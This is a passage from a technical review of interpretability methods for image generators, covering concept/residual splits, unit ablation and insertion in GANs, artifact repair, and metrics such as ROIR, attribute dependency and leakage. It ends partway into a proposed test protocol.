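If concepts and remainders are independent, samples with similar concepts are no more likely than others to have similar remainders. With $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts the averages from each table of similarities, the penalty is

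$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nHSIC}} = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KHKH)\;\text{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

The abbreviation stands for normalised Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion. The criterion runs from 0 for independence to 1 for full alignment between the two tables. In the example with $u = c^2$ and both widths $\sigma$ set to 1, it is 0.26, even though the covariance was 0.

Traeuble and colleagues tested it on simulated cells from 150 donors. The model had to turn a donor's cells from another part of the gut into cells of the ileum, the last part of the small intestine, while keeping what was particular to that donor. Tissue was a named concept, and the remainder had to preserve the donor's identity. They scored the model on 20 donors left out of training. The score is the distance from the edited cells to the donor's true ileum cells, divided by the distance from a pool of other donors'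 ileum cells to those same true cells. Ignoring the donor would give a score of 1, and lower scores are better.

The covariance penalty did well when moving to the ileum shifted gene activity by the same amount in every donor, with median scores of 0.06 to 0.09. In another version, each donor had a signature in 150 genes, positive in some donors and negative in others, which tripled in the ileum. The signature still averaged zero across donors, so tissue and gene activity were uncorrelated, but the variance was nine times as large in the ileum.

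| Penalty in the tripling version | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Kernel (nHSIC) | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

The covariance penalty failed at every weight because it moved the cells towards a generic ileum cell rather than the donor's own. Both penalties together worked very well at low weights but failed at a weight of 5, where the edited cells landed far from any real ones. At that weight, the combination also failed on the easy version, with a score of 2.02.

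On real gut cells, they withheld the ileum's stem cells and tried to produce them from stem cells of the rectum. With the covariance penalty, the edits hardly brought the cells closer to the target, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 at two weights. Adding the kernel penalty lowered the score to 0.41. These results come from single training runs on one real dataset. The best weight was 0.5 in the simulation but 10 on the real cells, so anyone who adopts the method will have to tune it. Covariance's blind spot is mathematical, so it also applies to GANs, but the study included no images and doesn't show how often information about smiles or trees remains in a GAN's remainder code undetected.

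Full independence may also be the wrong goal. Andersson and colleagues assume that everything outside the named concepts is independent of them. This is reasonable when the concept is a drug that an experimenter gives to some cells at random, but much less so for faces. Suppose "lipstick" is a named concept and gender isn't. The remainder then has to carry gender, which predicts lipstick. A penalty strong enough to make the remainder independent of lipstick would have to push some of the gender information into the lipstick slot or out of the code altogether. Besserve and colleagues raised the same objection to statistically independent factors. The split needs the decoder to take lipstick from the slot, even if lipstick could be predicted from the remainder. The intervention losses of Kulkarni and colleagues come closer to that requirement than an independence penalty does, though they allow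 any amount of unused concept information to stay in $u$.

### The autoencoder as a measuring instrument

Other researchers have started to use the bottleneck autoencoder as a tool, so its accuracy matters beyond image editing. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers that base their predictions on concepts are more robust than ordinary ones. They generated images, altered them in two ways and counted how often each classifier's prediction changed. "Geometric" changes add noise to the latent input, and "semantic" changes swap the logits of randomly chosen concepts in the autoencoder's code.

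The bird experiments used a StyleGAN with 15 concepts. A single swap changed the predicted species in 42.7% of images for the ordinary classifier and 45.0% for the concept-based one. Ten swaps changed it in about 90% for both. On a BigGAN-based set with ten broad categories and 18 concepts, one swap never changed the prediction, and ten swaps changed it about 6% of the time. The paper concludes that a concept bottleneck changes where a classifier is weak but does not remove its weaknesses. Under deliberate attack, the concept-based classifier was more robust to changes in the latent input but less robust to changes in the concepts.

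The autoencoder's training does not guarantee that the two codes match their labels, "geometric" and "semantic". Zhang and colleagues describe a swap as changing high-level attributes while "preserving the underlying geometric structure". But the reconstruction loss applies to unedited codes and the intervention losses protect only named concepts, so a swap could also turn the bird's head or move its branch. Kulkarni and colleagues did not measure such side effects, and the steerability metric is not designed to detect them.

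A swap may also fail to change its own concept in the image. Zhang and colleagues count changed concepts with small classifiers that take the swapped code as input, so five swaps always count as five changes. In the earlier bird experiment, editing the code made the concept appear in only 10.52% of images. Zhang and colleagues use a different autoencoder with more concepts, and it may work better. But if it behaves at all similarly, many swaps changed the predicted species without changing the concept they were named after. Some of those species changes could be legitimate, since a single marking can distinguish two species, but others could come from a new pose or a blurred wing.

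The noise changes concepts as well as geometry. At a strength of 0.3, it changed an average of 2.14 concepts per bird, as measured by the encoder itself, so the two kinds of alteration overlap.

The comparison between the classifiers is more reliable than the labels, because both were given the same altered pictures. On birds, the concept-based classifier changed its answer more often at every strength, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant only for five swaps (80.1% against 77.7%). Calling this a weakness against changes in meaning would require showing that the swaps changed the meaning and little else.

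## Testing the concept part by switching it off and on

A unit that dissection labels "tree" is active where trees appear, but it may not help draw them. Suppose units 1 and 2 always have the same value, and the later layers draw a tree with strength $3r_1 + 0 \cdot r_2$. Both units have the same IoU with trees, but changing unit 2 has no effect on the tree. Testing one unit at a time can miss units that do help. If two units can each produce a tree alone, switching off either one leaves the tree in place. Bau and colleagues therefore followed dissection with experiments that switch whole sets of units off and on.

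### The average causal effect

Let $U$ be a set of units and $P$ a set of positions. Ablation forces those units to zero at those positions, and insertion forces them to constants $k$:

$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\overline{U,P}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\overline{U,P}})$$

Here $r_{\overline{U,P}}$ is the residual, which is everything that isn't forced. The vector $k$ contains each unit's average value where the object appears, with more weight on positions that the object covers more fully.

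If $s_c(x)$ is the share of pixels that the segmentation model assigns to object $c$, the average causal effect of $U$ on $c$ is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x)]$, the object's normal share, makes common and rare objects comparable.

Suppose trees fill 10% of pixels normally, 25% after insertion and 2% after ablation. The effect is 25% − 2% = 23%. Dividing by the normal 10% gives a normalised effect of 2.3, of which insertion contributes 1.5 and ablation 0.8.

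A very different set of units can have the same total. If insertion raised trees to 33% and ablation left them at 10%, the normalised effect would again be 2.3, but the generator could still produce all its usual trees without those units. Ablation can never contribute more than 1, because it can only remove the trees already there, while insertion can contribute up to 9 here and even more for rarer objects. It therefore helps to look at the two halves separately. For removals, Bau and colleagues report the share of the object's pixels that disappears.

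### Searching for a causal set

Since trying every set of 20 units is hopeless, Bau and colleagues give each unit $u$ a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, which controls how strongly they intervene on it. With $\mathbb{U}$ for all the units in the layer, the partial interventions are

$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha) \odot r_{\mathbb{U},P},\; r_{\mathbb{U},\overline{P}}\big), \qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha) \odot r_{\mathbb{U},P},\; r_{\mathbb{U},\overline{P}}\big)$$

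If a unit has a value of 4, its constant is 10 and its weight is 0.5, partial ablation lowers it to 2 and partial insertion raises it to 7. Because the weights vary continuously, a computer can improve them in small steps. The search looks for

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\big)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises large weights, since otherwise the search could include every unit with even a tiny effect. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

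The search sets each unit's starting weight from its IoU, with $\alpha_u = \text{IoU}_{u,c} / \max_v \text{IoU}_{v,c}$. If the best-matching unit has an IoU of 0.30 and another has 0.15, their weights start at 1 and 0.5. Each step adjusts the weights using a small random sample of images and positions, then resets any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1.

For a rare object, most positions would be uninformative for the search. In church scenes, for example, sky and grass almost never contain a door, whatever the units do. Bau and colleagues therefore draw half of the positions from those that already contain the object, and half from those that don't but would if all the units were set to $k$. They use this selection only for the search. To evaluate the result, they ablate across the whole image and insert at positions drawn uniformly.

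Finally, they keep the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero. Using the same number each time makes objects and generators comparable, but an object may need more or fewer units.

The segmentation model both guides the search and scores its result, so the search could in principle exploit the model's mistakes. This is less of a worry than for searches that edit one image at a time, because a single set of 512 weights has to work on every image.

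*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* uses a different method for units that can replace each other. It removes many combinations of filters and averages each filter's contribution across them. This average is the Shapley value from game theory. If two filters can each produce a tree alone, removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit, because a filter contributes the whole tree when the other is absent and nothing when the other is present.

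### Removing people, chairs and trees

Bau and colleagues took a generator of conference rooms and, for each of five kinds of object, switched off 20 of its 512 units. They measured the effect on 1,000 images. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

Anything that still appears after an ablation must come from the residual. In this generator, the residual can produce chairs but does little to produce people. Bau and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how far the generator has learned to treat each object as optional. Chairs define a conference room, so it may never have learned to leave them out.

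The limit of 20 units could also explain the result. The living-room generator had 65 sofa units in one layer, and if this generator has a similar number of chair units, switching off 20 would remove only part of the concept. Switching off more units could help distinguish the explanations, but would also be more likely to damage other objects.

Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, about as hard as the tables and chairs had been. Bau and colleagues point out that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so few of the training photographs show a bedroom without one. In some other scenes, the windows shrank or turned into similar-looking objects such as paintings, perhaps because the residual still specified something rectangular on the wall.

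In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the test on trees in a generator of church images. They took the 20 units in layer 4 with the highest IoU for trees, without searching for $\alpha$. Switching these units off reduced tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images, while buildings stayed the same. So the units cause trees, but almost half of the tree pixels didn't depend on them.

Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator models parts of the building that aren't visible in the final image. If so, the residual already contained information about the wall. But the later layers might instead fill any gap with something that suits its surroundings. Checking whether a classifier can detect a wall in the residual before the ablation would help decide between these explanations.

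### Inserting doors

To insert a door, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their constants at a single position in layer 4 of a church generator. On a building, this usually worked best where there was already a window, but it also worked on brick. The new doors matched their buildings in orientation, size, material and style. Inserting a door where there already was one could make the existing door larger.

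The 20 forced values were the same every time, so the differences between the doors must have come from the residual. The concept part made the generator draw a door, and the residual added details that suited the building.

The same insertion produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The residual can therefore block a concept as well as complete it. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tried the insertion at every feature map position in 10,000 images. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially on top of windows, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

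These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the 2018 question, under which the residual should barely affect the object. Producing a door requires both the door units and a suitable location. This also affects how well the units work as controls. Bau and colleagues built a drawing program, GANpaint, in which each button switches 20 units, and trying to add a door in an unsuitable location often has no effect.

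To find out where in the network the context takes effect, Bau and colleagues inserted door units at a sample of positions in layer 4 and measured the change in every later layer. They divided the change in each channel by the channel's average magnitude so that channels with large values wouldn't dominate. The change started small, grew from layer to layer, and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, the last before the image, the change was larger for insertions near buildings than for those near trees or sky.

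Whether a door appears therefore depends on the layers after the cut. Bau and colleagues describe those layers as able to veto the door, but they list the mechanism as an open question. Door values surrounded by sky values may never have occurred in training, so the later layers may never have learned to turn them into a door, rather than having learned a rule against doors in the sky.

An insertion can also affect distant parts of the image. Adding windows to the walls of a generated kitchen made reflections appear on shiny tables. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reversed this relationship by changing the weights of one layer along a single direction, so that adding windows made the reflections weaker. The reflection is thus not part of the window units, and the network's response to a window can be changed without changing the units that insert it.

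### Switching off artifacts

Some units produce defects instead of objects. To find them, Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 images, looked at the ten that activated each unit most, and picked 20 units in layer 4 whose images had obvious defects. This took about ten minutes. They then switched the 20 units off and compared the results with 50,000 real images. People also judged which of two versions of an image looked more realistic.

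| Version | FID | Judgments preferring it to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The improvement is large, and switching off random units had no effect. But Bau and colleagues calculated FID on 10,000 images chosen because they strongly activated the artifact units, so the table shows how well the repair works on images that are likely to be faulty. The gain for average output is probably smaller, because switching off a unit does little when it was barely active. In a later summary, Bau and colleagues reported somewhat different results for the same kind of test. FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and the repaired images were preferred in 79.0% of judgments.

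*Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) tested the repair on images that people had labelled as faulty, 1,000 from each of three Progressive GANs. It compared several ways of choosing units. One was the automatic method of Bau and colleagues, which picks the units whose most activating images have the worst FID. Another trained a classifier on labelled faults, used it to highlight the faulty regions of an image, and picked the units whose activity overlapped those regions most.

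| Version | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty images, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units matched to faulty regions off | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Units turned down in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

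These FID scores use only 1,000 real images, so they aren't comparable with those from 2018. The automatic method again helped on churches and bedrooms. On faces, it made the images worse, even worse than switching off random units did. A unit can have a bad FID without causing faults, for example because the images that activate it most are unusual. Tousi and colleagues found one such unit in the church generator, and its images looked natural.

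The most successful method reduces the activations of 20% of the units in each of several successive layers, rather than setting them to zero. The reduction is larger for units that match the faulty regions more closely. Afterwards, people relabelled 47% to 55% of the images as normal. Switching off more units in a single layer removed more of a stain from one church image, but it also damaged the church and the trees.

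The repair sometimes removed glasses from faces along with a fault in the background. Tousi and colleagues suspect that their classifier had learned to treat glasses as a sign of a faulty image. A causal test can show that units produce what a classifier detects even if the classifier detects the wrong thing.

### Repairs on newer generators

Tousi and colleagues also adapted their method to newer designs, where it helped only a little, as it had on the Progressive GAN faces. On 100 faulty faces from each generator, FID fell from 117.91 to 113.08 for StyleGAN2 and from 145.15 to 143.85 for U-Net GAN, a variant of BigGAN. They had to score the units separately for each image in these designs because a fixed list of artifact units was difficult to define.

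Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, had more success with StyleGAN2. They treated each number in the feature map as a neuron and measured how often it was above zero across 30,000 inputs. They proposed that rarely active neurons produce the unusual parts of an image, including the faults. They switched off different groups of active neurons in three early layers and calculated FID for 1,300 faces that people had labelled as faulty.

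| Neurons switched off | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| Active for at most 30% of inputs | 29.6 |
| Active for more than 70% of inputs | 155.1 |
| A random 30% of active neurons | 178.0 |

The contrast with random neurons is less conclusive than it looks, because the two groups may differ greatly in size. The random control always removed 30% of the active neurons, and rarely active neurons probably make up a smaller share of those. When neurons were ablated only in the first layer, removing random neurons even gave a slightly better FID (43.5) than removing rarely active ones (44.9).

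Rarely active neurons also contribute variety. Faces generated with many of them active scored lower on fidelity than faces with few (0.76 against 0.91) but higher on diversity (0.48 against 0.22). The labellers also counted strange objects resembling hats, hands or microphones as faults, so part of the improvement may come from making faces more ordinary. In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) detected and corrected faulty images without labels or outside networks.

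Bau and colleagues also tested ablation on a fault with a clear outline in StyleGAN2. Their church generator sometimes drew text like stock-photo watermarks. They marked the text in ten images, found the units most correlated with it, and counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units off | 0 | 6 |
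| 60 units off | 0 | 4 |
| One-direction change to the weights | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the number of units removed only two more watermarks and began to distort the rest of the picture. The last row uses a different kind of intervention, which changes how a layer responds to text instead of switching off the channels that carry it. If $W$ contains the layer's weights and $r_p$ is the input at one position, the new output is

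$$W' r_p = W r_p + b\,(q^\top r_p), \qquad q = C^{-1} r_*$$

where $r_*$ is a typical input at text positions and $C$ describes how the input channels vary together. The factor $q^\top r_p$ measures how much text is present, and $b$ is the correction to add. This is again a pair of reading and writing directions, and $q$ has the same form as the direction of the best linear classifier. To find $b$, Bau and colleagues used an image in which switching off 30 units had removed the text successfully. The new intervention then worked more widely than the ablation it had copied, with few changes to the rest of the images. This suggests that the text in StyleGAN2 follows a direction across many channels, so that whole channels are a poor unit of removal.

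### Are zeros and constants fair tests?

The forced values may push the feature map outside its normal range, an objection Besserve and colleagues raised to interventions like those of Bau and colleagues. The change in the image could then show only how the network responds to an unnatural state.

Setting units to their average values can still produce a combination that never occurs. Suppose the generator draws leafy trees with the values (2, 0) in two units and bare trees with (0, 2). The average is (1, 1), which never occurs. The objection applies more strongly to the 2020 door experiments than to those from 2018, because the 2020 experiments set all 20 units at once, each to a threshold that it exceeds only about 1% of the time. Inserting a concept at a single position creates another unusual combination, because the neighbouring positions keep their old values.

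Zero can be an ordinary value for some units and an extreme one for others. Each of the neurons that Choi and colleagues switched off is inactive for at least 70% of inputs, so switching off any one of them leaves it in roughly its usual state. Having all of them off at once could still be unusual.

Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention on other networks, including one that shifts features by the difference between two averages. All three moved the networks' internal states away from their natural distribution. This matters for the claim that the generator normally uses those 20 units to draw trees, though not for someone who only wants a picture without trees.

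The control with random units shows that switching off just any 20 units doesn't have the same effect, but it doesn't settle the objection about range, because the two ablations may change the feature map by very different amounts. In the artifact experiment, Bau and colleagues chose images in which the artifact units were highly active. If those units averaged 8 and the random ones averaged 1, zeroing the artifact units would change the feature map eight times as much. A stricter control would zero 20 other units that were equally active.

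Copying values from another generated image addresses the objection more directly. To remove a tree, one could copy the values of the tree units from an image with no tree at that position. These values would occur together naturally, unlike a vector of averages, but their combination with the residual could still be out of range. If the tree disappeared with copied values as well as with zeros, the effect would probably not be an artefact of using zero. Besserve and colleagues swapped other groups of channels in other generators, so their results don't settle this for the tree and door units.

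Liu and Chen list two further options from later research. Causal scrubbing takes replacement values from other inputs, which keeps the test closer to natural states. Optimal ablation uses the constant that disturbs the network least. For tree units, optimal ablation would give a more cautious estimate than setting them to zero, because less of the effect would come from the disturbance itself.

Even with a natural replacement value, ablation can underestimate what a unit does, because later parts of the network can compensate for the change (self-repair). The chairs that remained in the conference rooms may therefore depend more on the 20 chair units in normal operation than the ablation suggests.

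## Measuring what else changes

Even if switching off a set of units removes the trees from a scene, the split may not be faithful. The edit may also have changed the buildings, and the residual may still contain enough information to draw a tree. Several measures exist for unwanted changes to the image, some based on pixels and others on attributes such as age or hair colour. Checking whether the residual still contains the concept requires tests on the residual itself.

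### Change outside the target region

Oldfield and colleagues wanted to measure how well PandA's edits stay in the part of the image that the user selects. Their region-of-interest ratio (ROIR) divides the change outside the target region by the change inside it, and averages this over $N$ images:

$$\text{ROIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert (1-M)\odot(x_i - x_i')\rVert}{\lVert M\odot(x_i-x_i')\rVert}$$

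The mask $M$ is 1 in the region and 0 elsewhere. The original image is $x_i$, and the edited image is $x_i'$. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A lower score means the edit is more local.

Suppose the eyes cover two pixels and the rest of the picture covers 25. An edit changes the eye pixels by 3 and 4 and every other pixel by 1. The change inside the eyes is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ and the change outside is $\sqrt{25} = 5$. The ratio is 1, even though each outside pixel changed much less, because there are many more pixels outside the eyes.

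Oldfield and colleagues compared six methods on 10,000 face images per edit. Two of them, LowRankGAN and ReSeFa, look for latent directions that affect a region the user has marked.

| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeFa | 5.01 | 6.89 | 3.45 | 5.04 |
| GANSpace | 2.80 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 2.44 |
| ReSeFa | 2.21 | 2.92 | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| LowRankGAN | 1.78 | 5.07 | 1.82 | 2.31 |
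| StyleSpace | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 |
| PandA | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

PandA has the lowest score in every column. Its score of 1.04 means that the edit changed the rest of the picture about as much in total as it changed the eyes. Because eyes are small, the change outside them is spread over many more pixels. If the eyes fill 5% of the image, a typical pixel outside them changed about a quarter as much as a typical eye pixel. By the same calculation, SeFa's score of 5.01 means that a typical pixel outside the eyes changed slightly more than a typical eye pixel. On six further edits with 1,000 images each, PandA scored between 0.41 (lighter eyebrows) and 0.80 (a wider nose), while StyleSpace scored between 1.50 and 2.52.

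The score is an average of ratios, so a few images in which the edit barely changed its target can dominate it. If one image changes by 2 outside the target and 4 inside, and another by 2 outside and 0.5 inside, the ratios are 0.5 and 4. Their average is 2.25, even though the total change is smaller outside (4) than inside (4.5).

More seriously, the ratio counts every change outside the region as a mistake. When PandA removes a tree but leaves its shadow, it scores better than a method that also removed the shadow would. The reflections that appeared on kitchen tables when Bau and colleagues added windows would count as mistakes too.

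Oldfield and colleagues noticed extra artifacts when editing feature maps, but the artifacts don't show up in their FID scores. PandA scored 28.9 to 29.9 on the four edits, and the other methods mostly scored between 29 and 32. FID may be insensitive to these artifacts, though, and without a score for unedited faces, we can't tell how much any of the edits reduced image quality.

### Changes in other attributes

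Because the lips are inside the mouth region, the ratio can't detect a smile edit that also adds lipstick. Attribute Dependency (AD), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020 along with StyleSpace, could detect it. They take faces that lack the target attribute $t$, such as grey hair, and edit each one until a classifier's raw score for grey hair has moved by a fixed amount. They then record how far the scores for the $k$ other attributes have moved:

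$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right], \qquad \text{max-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here $\Delta l_i$ is the size of the change in the score for attribute $i$, and $\sigma(l_i)$ is that score's standard deviation over many generated images. Suppose adding grey hair moves the age score by 1.5, the glasses score by 0.4 and the smile score by 0, and their standard deviations are 1.5, 2 and 1. The three ratios are 1, 0.2 and 0, so the mean is 0.4 and the maximum is 1. If 30 other attributes were measured and only the age score changed, by one standard deviation, the mean would be about 0.03. The maximum would still be 1, which makes it important when an edit has one large side effect.

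Wu and colleagues ran the test on 3,000 faces. As a control, they kept the style code fixed and redrew only the generator's random noise, which slightly alters hair, skin and background. This alone changed the classifiers' scores a little, so a small AD may just be random variation.

Wu and colleagues compared StyleSpace with InterFaceGAN, which edits in $\mathcal{W}$, and GANSpace, which can apply a direction to selected layers and so edits in $\mathcal{W}+$. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, StyleSpace had the lowest mean and maximum AD at every edit strength. Its edits also changed the person's identity least, as measured by a face-recognition network. However, the choice of attributes favours StyleSpace. Each of these three attributes has a channel that Wu and colleagues had already checked by hand for side effects, while ten of their 26 attributes have no such channel. They also kept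 only faces on which all three methods reached the target, so the comparison doesn't account for how often each method fails.

AD also inherits the biases of its classifiers. Wu and colleagues found that the lipstick classifier could miss strong lipstick on men and the grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on women. They therefore use the change in a score and ignore whether the score is positive or negative. This helps, but if the lipstick score partly reflects gender, a gender edit will raise it even when no lipstick appears.

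Human labels avoid this problem but take more work to collect. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used StyleGAN2 to make grids of faces that varied in attributes such as hair length and skin tone, and ran two gender classifiers on them. If the generator had also shortened the hair when it darkened the skin, they could have blamed skin tone for errors that hair length caused. So they had people label the generated faces and used the labels to account for unintended changes. In their experiment, the classifiers' errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, whereas a conventional test on ordinary photographs had pointed to gender and skin tone.

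A newer measure, used in *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), divides the average change in the target's score by the average change in the other scores. The paper tests edits to sparse codes in diffusion models. For smiles, its method scored 4.5 and the best of five other editing methods scored 3.4, but the gap isn't conclusive, because there were only 32 images per attribute and both standard deviations were above 2. Passing the images through the same pipeline without an edit gave 0.7, a useful baseline. As the edits got stronger, the side effects grew along with the smile, and the ratio stayed nearly constant. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how large the side effects are, whereas AD compares methods at the same amount of target change.

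Steerability doesn't measure side effects. Kulkarni and colleagues admit that an edit that adds a smile still counts as a success if it also changes the person's hair colour, and they say an automated metric can't easily detect such changes. That seems too pessimistic for this example, since AD uses classifiers for several hair colours and the hair is outside the mouth region that ROIR would use. But neither measure would detect a change in the shape of the teeth without a classifier trained for it.

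### Side effects from correlated data

Many side effects follow correlations in the training photographs. Before restricting edits to a few layers, Shabrina and colleagues added bangs to men's faces with an existing text-guided editor that changes all 18 layers. In their examples, the men also gained makeup and looked less male. The researchers attribute this to training data in which bangs appear mostly on women. They also measured changes of 0.13 to 0.16 in the layers they associate with gender and makeup, but these figures describe the latent code, so only the example images show visible changes. The editor learned what "bangs" means from CLIP, which matches pictures with text, so the association with women could come from CLIP as well as from the generator.

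Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the attributes that had no clean channel. In the training photographs, high cheekbones correlate with smiling, big lips with skin colour, and bags under the eyes with eye size.

Correlations in the training data are a mathematical reason to expect such mixtures in a generator's random input $z$. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of men and women, and half of the women but only 5% of the men have bangs. If one component of $z$ controlled gender and another controlled bangs, the two attributes would be independent, so 27.5% of the generated men would have bangs. The discriminator could detect the excess, and training would push the generator away from this arrangement. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* proves a general version for continuous factors such as foot length and body height. If the factors are correlated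 in the data, a model with independent inputs can match the data exactly only if those inputs mix the factors. The proof doesn't apply to feature maps, whose units can depend on the same inputs, so a clean split inside the generator remains possible.

Other unwanted changes come from how an experiment is set up. In *Explainable Pathomics Feature Visualization via Correlation-aware Conditional Feature Editing* (2026), changing one property of a cell nucleus in StyleGAN2 images, such as its size, also changed its texture and intensity. But while the diffusion method in the comparison edited the same nucleus, the StyleGAN2 baseline generated a new one for each target value, so some of the variation would probably have appeared even if the properties were uncorrelated.

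### A fault of the split or a true report

Suppose someone adds bangs by changing only the concept part of a feature map, and the face also gains makeup. If the examples used to find the bangs direction were mostly women, the direction may also encode makeup, which is a fault of the split. Or the direction may encode only bangs, and the later layers may add makeup when bangs are present. In that case the split is not at fault, and the makeup reflects an association the generator learned.

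One way to tell whether the split or the generator caused the added makeup is to look for another concept part that adds bangs without makeup. If one exists, the first split was at fault. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed it. Shabrina and colleagues' restricted edit is a similar alternative that produces fewer makeup artifacts, though it changes the latent code instead of the feature maps. At least part of the original side effect therefore came from the edit, not from StyleGAN2 being unable to draw bangs without makeup.

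Someone auditing a generator may want to see these side effects. Kulkarni and colleagues pushed some concept codes beyond their normal edited values and found that hair or skin colour sometimes changed too. They suggest using such changes to find biases and spurious correlations. This is reasonable if the concept slot is clean, but if it isn't, the correlation may come from the labels used to train the bottleneck.

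Sometimes the concepts overlap. A broad smile lifts the cheeks, so a higher cheekbone score is partly a correct result. *Omni-Attribute* (2025) describes a system that transfers a chosen attribute from one picture to another. When used to transfer Vincent van Gogh's identity, it mostly transferred his hairstyle as well, and the paper leaves open whether hairstyle is part of identity. No measurement can settle that, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which changes are allowed.

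Projecting out an unwanted direction can also weaken the intended change when two attributes genuinely overlap, as Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*. They edited 12 facial movements separately in a diffusion-based face generator. When they had labels for related movements, they included those labels while learning each direction, so that the direction didn't have to account for those movements too. For attributes without labels in that dataset, such as glasses, they used projection and chose what to project out by trial.

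The average absolute correlation between movements was 0.16 in real photographs and 0.09 in the generated ones, which may be about as low as the design allows. Each generated image had exactly one movement activated. If each of 12 movements is activated equally often in this way, any two have a correlation of −1/11, or about −0.09, even when every edit is perfect. The low correlation is therefore compatible with very clean edits, but the design alone would have broken up many of the natural correlations.

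### Concept information in the residual

An edit can be free of side effects and still leave most of the concept in the residual. If $c$ is the concept and $u$ the residual, the information that remains is

$$I(c;\,u) = H(c) - H(c \mid u)$$

where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the concept and $H(c \mid u)$ is the uncertainty left after seeing the residual. A classifier trained on the residual gives a lower bound. If half of the images show a smile, $H(c)$ is 1 bit. If the classifier's average log loss on new images is 0.6 bits, the residual contains at least 0.4 bits about smiling, and a better classifier might find more.

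Some of this information may belong there, as when a residual that carries gender predicts lipstick. To allow for this, one can condition on gender, $g$:

$$I(c;\,u \mid g) = H(c \mid g) - H(c \mid g, u)$$

In practice, this means testing whether the residual predicts lipstick separately among women and among men. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses a formula with the same form for bottleneck classifiers. It measures how much information the predicted concepts contain about the final label beyond what the true concepts contain. This is leakage in the other direction, into the concept part.

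A low leakage score may only mean that the information bypassed the part being measured. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two published leakage scores to four kinds of bottleneck classifier. A standard one scored 0.052 and 0.012, while a design called ECBM scored 0.002 and 0.000. But ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so it could use extra information without encoding it in those concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage. StyleGAN has a similar bypass, because the later layers also receive $w$. A classifier given only the rest of $r$ would miss any information about the concept that enters through $w$ in those layers.

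One can test whether the generator uses this information by combining the concept part of a smiling face with the residual from a face that isn't smiling, then checking whether the smile remains. The combined feature maps may be unlike those the generator normally produces, so the resulting images also need a quality check.

### A test protocol

Taken together, these measures suggest the following procedure, with new images at every step.

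1. **Concept change.** Add the concept to images that lack it and remove it from images that have it. Count the successes separately, using a classifier that played no role in finding the concept part, and have people check a sample.
2. **Change elsewhere.** Compute ROIR if the concept has a location in the image. Compute mean and maximum AD with the same amount of target change for every method.
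3. **Concept information in the residual.** Train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the residual, then swap residuals between images.
4. **Image quality.** Compare the FID of edited and unedited images from the same random inputs, and look at the worst images individually.
5. **Random controls.** Repeat the tests with a random concept part that has the same number of units or directions. Scale its edit to change the feature map by the same amount, and also run the measurements without any edit.

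The random control is an exception to the rule for AD in step 2, because a random direction usually can't produce the required change in the target.

In a hypothetical example, one layer of a face generator is split so that the concept part is a single "smile" direction. AD covers 30 other attributes.

| Measurement | Smile direction | Random direction | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
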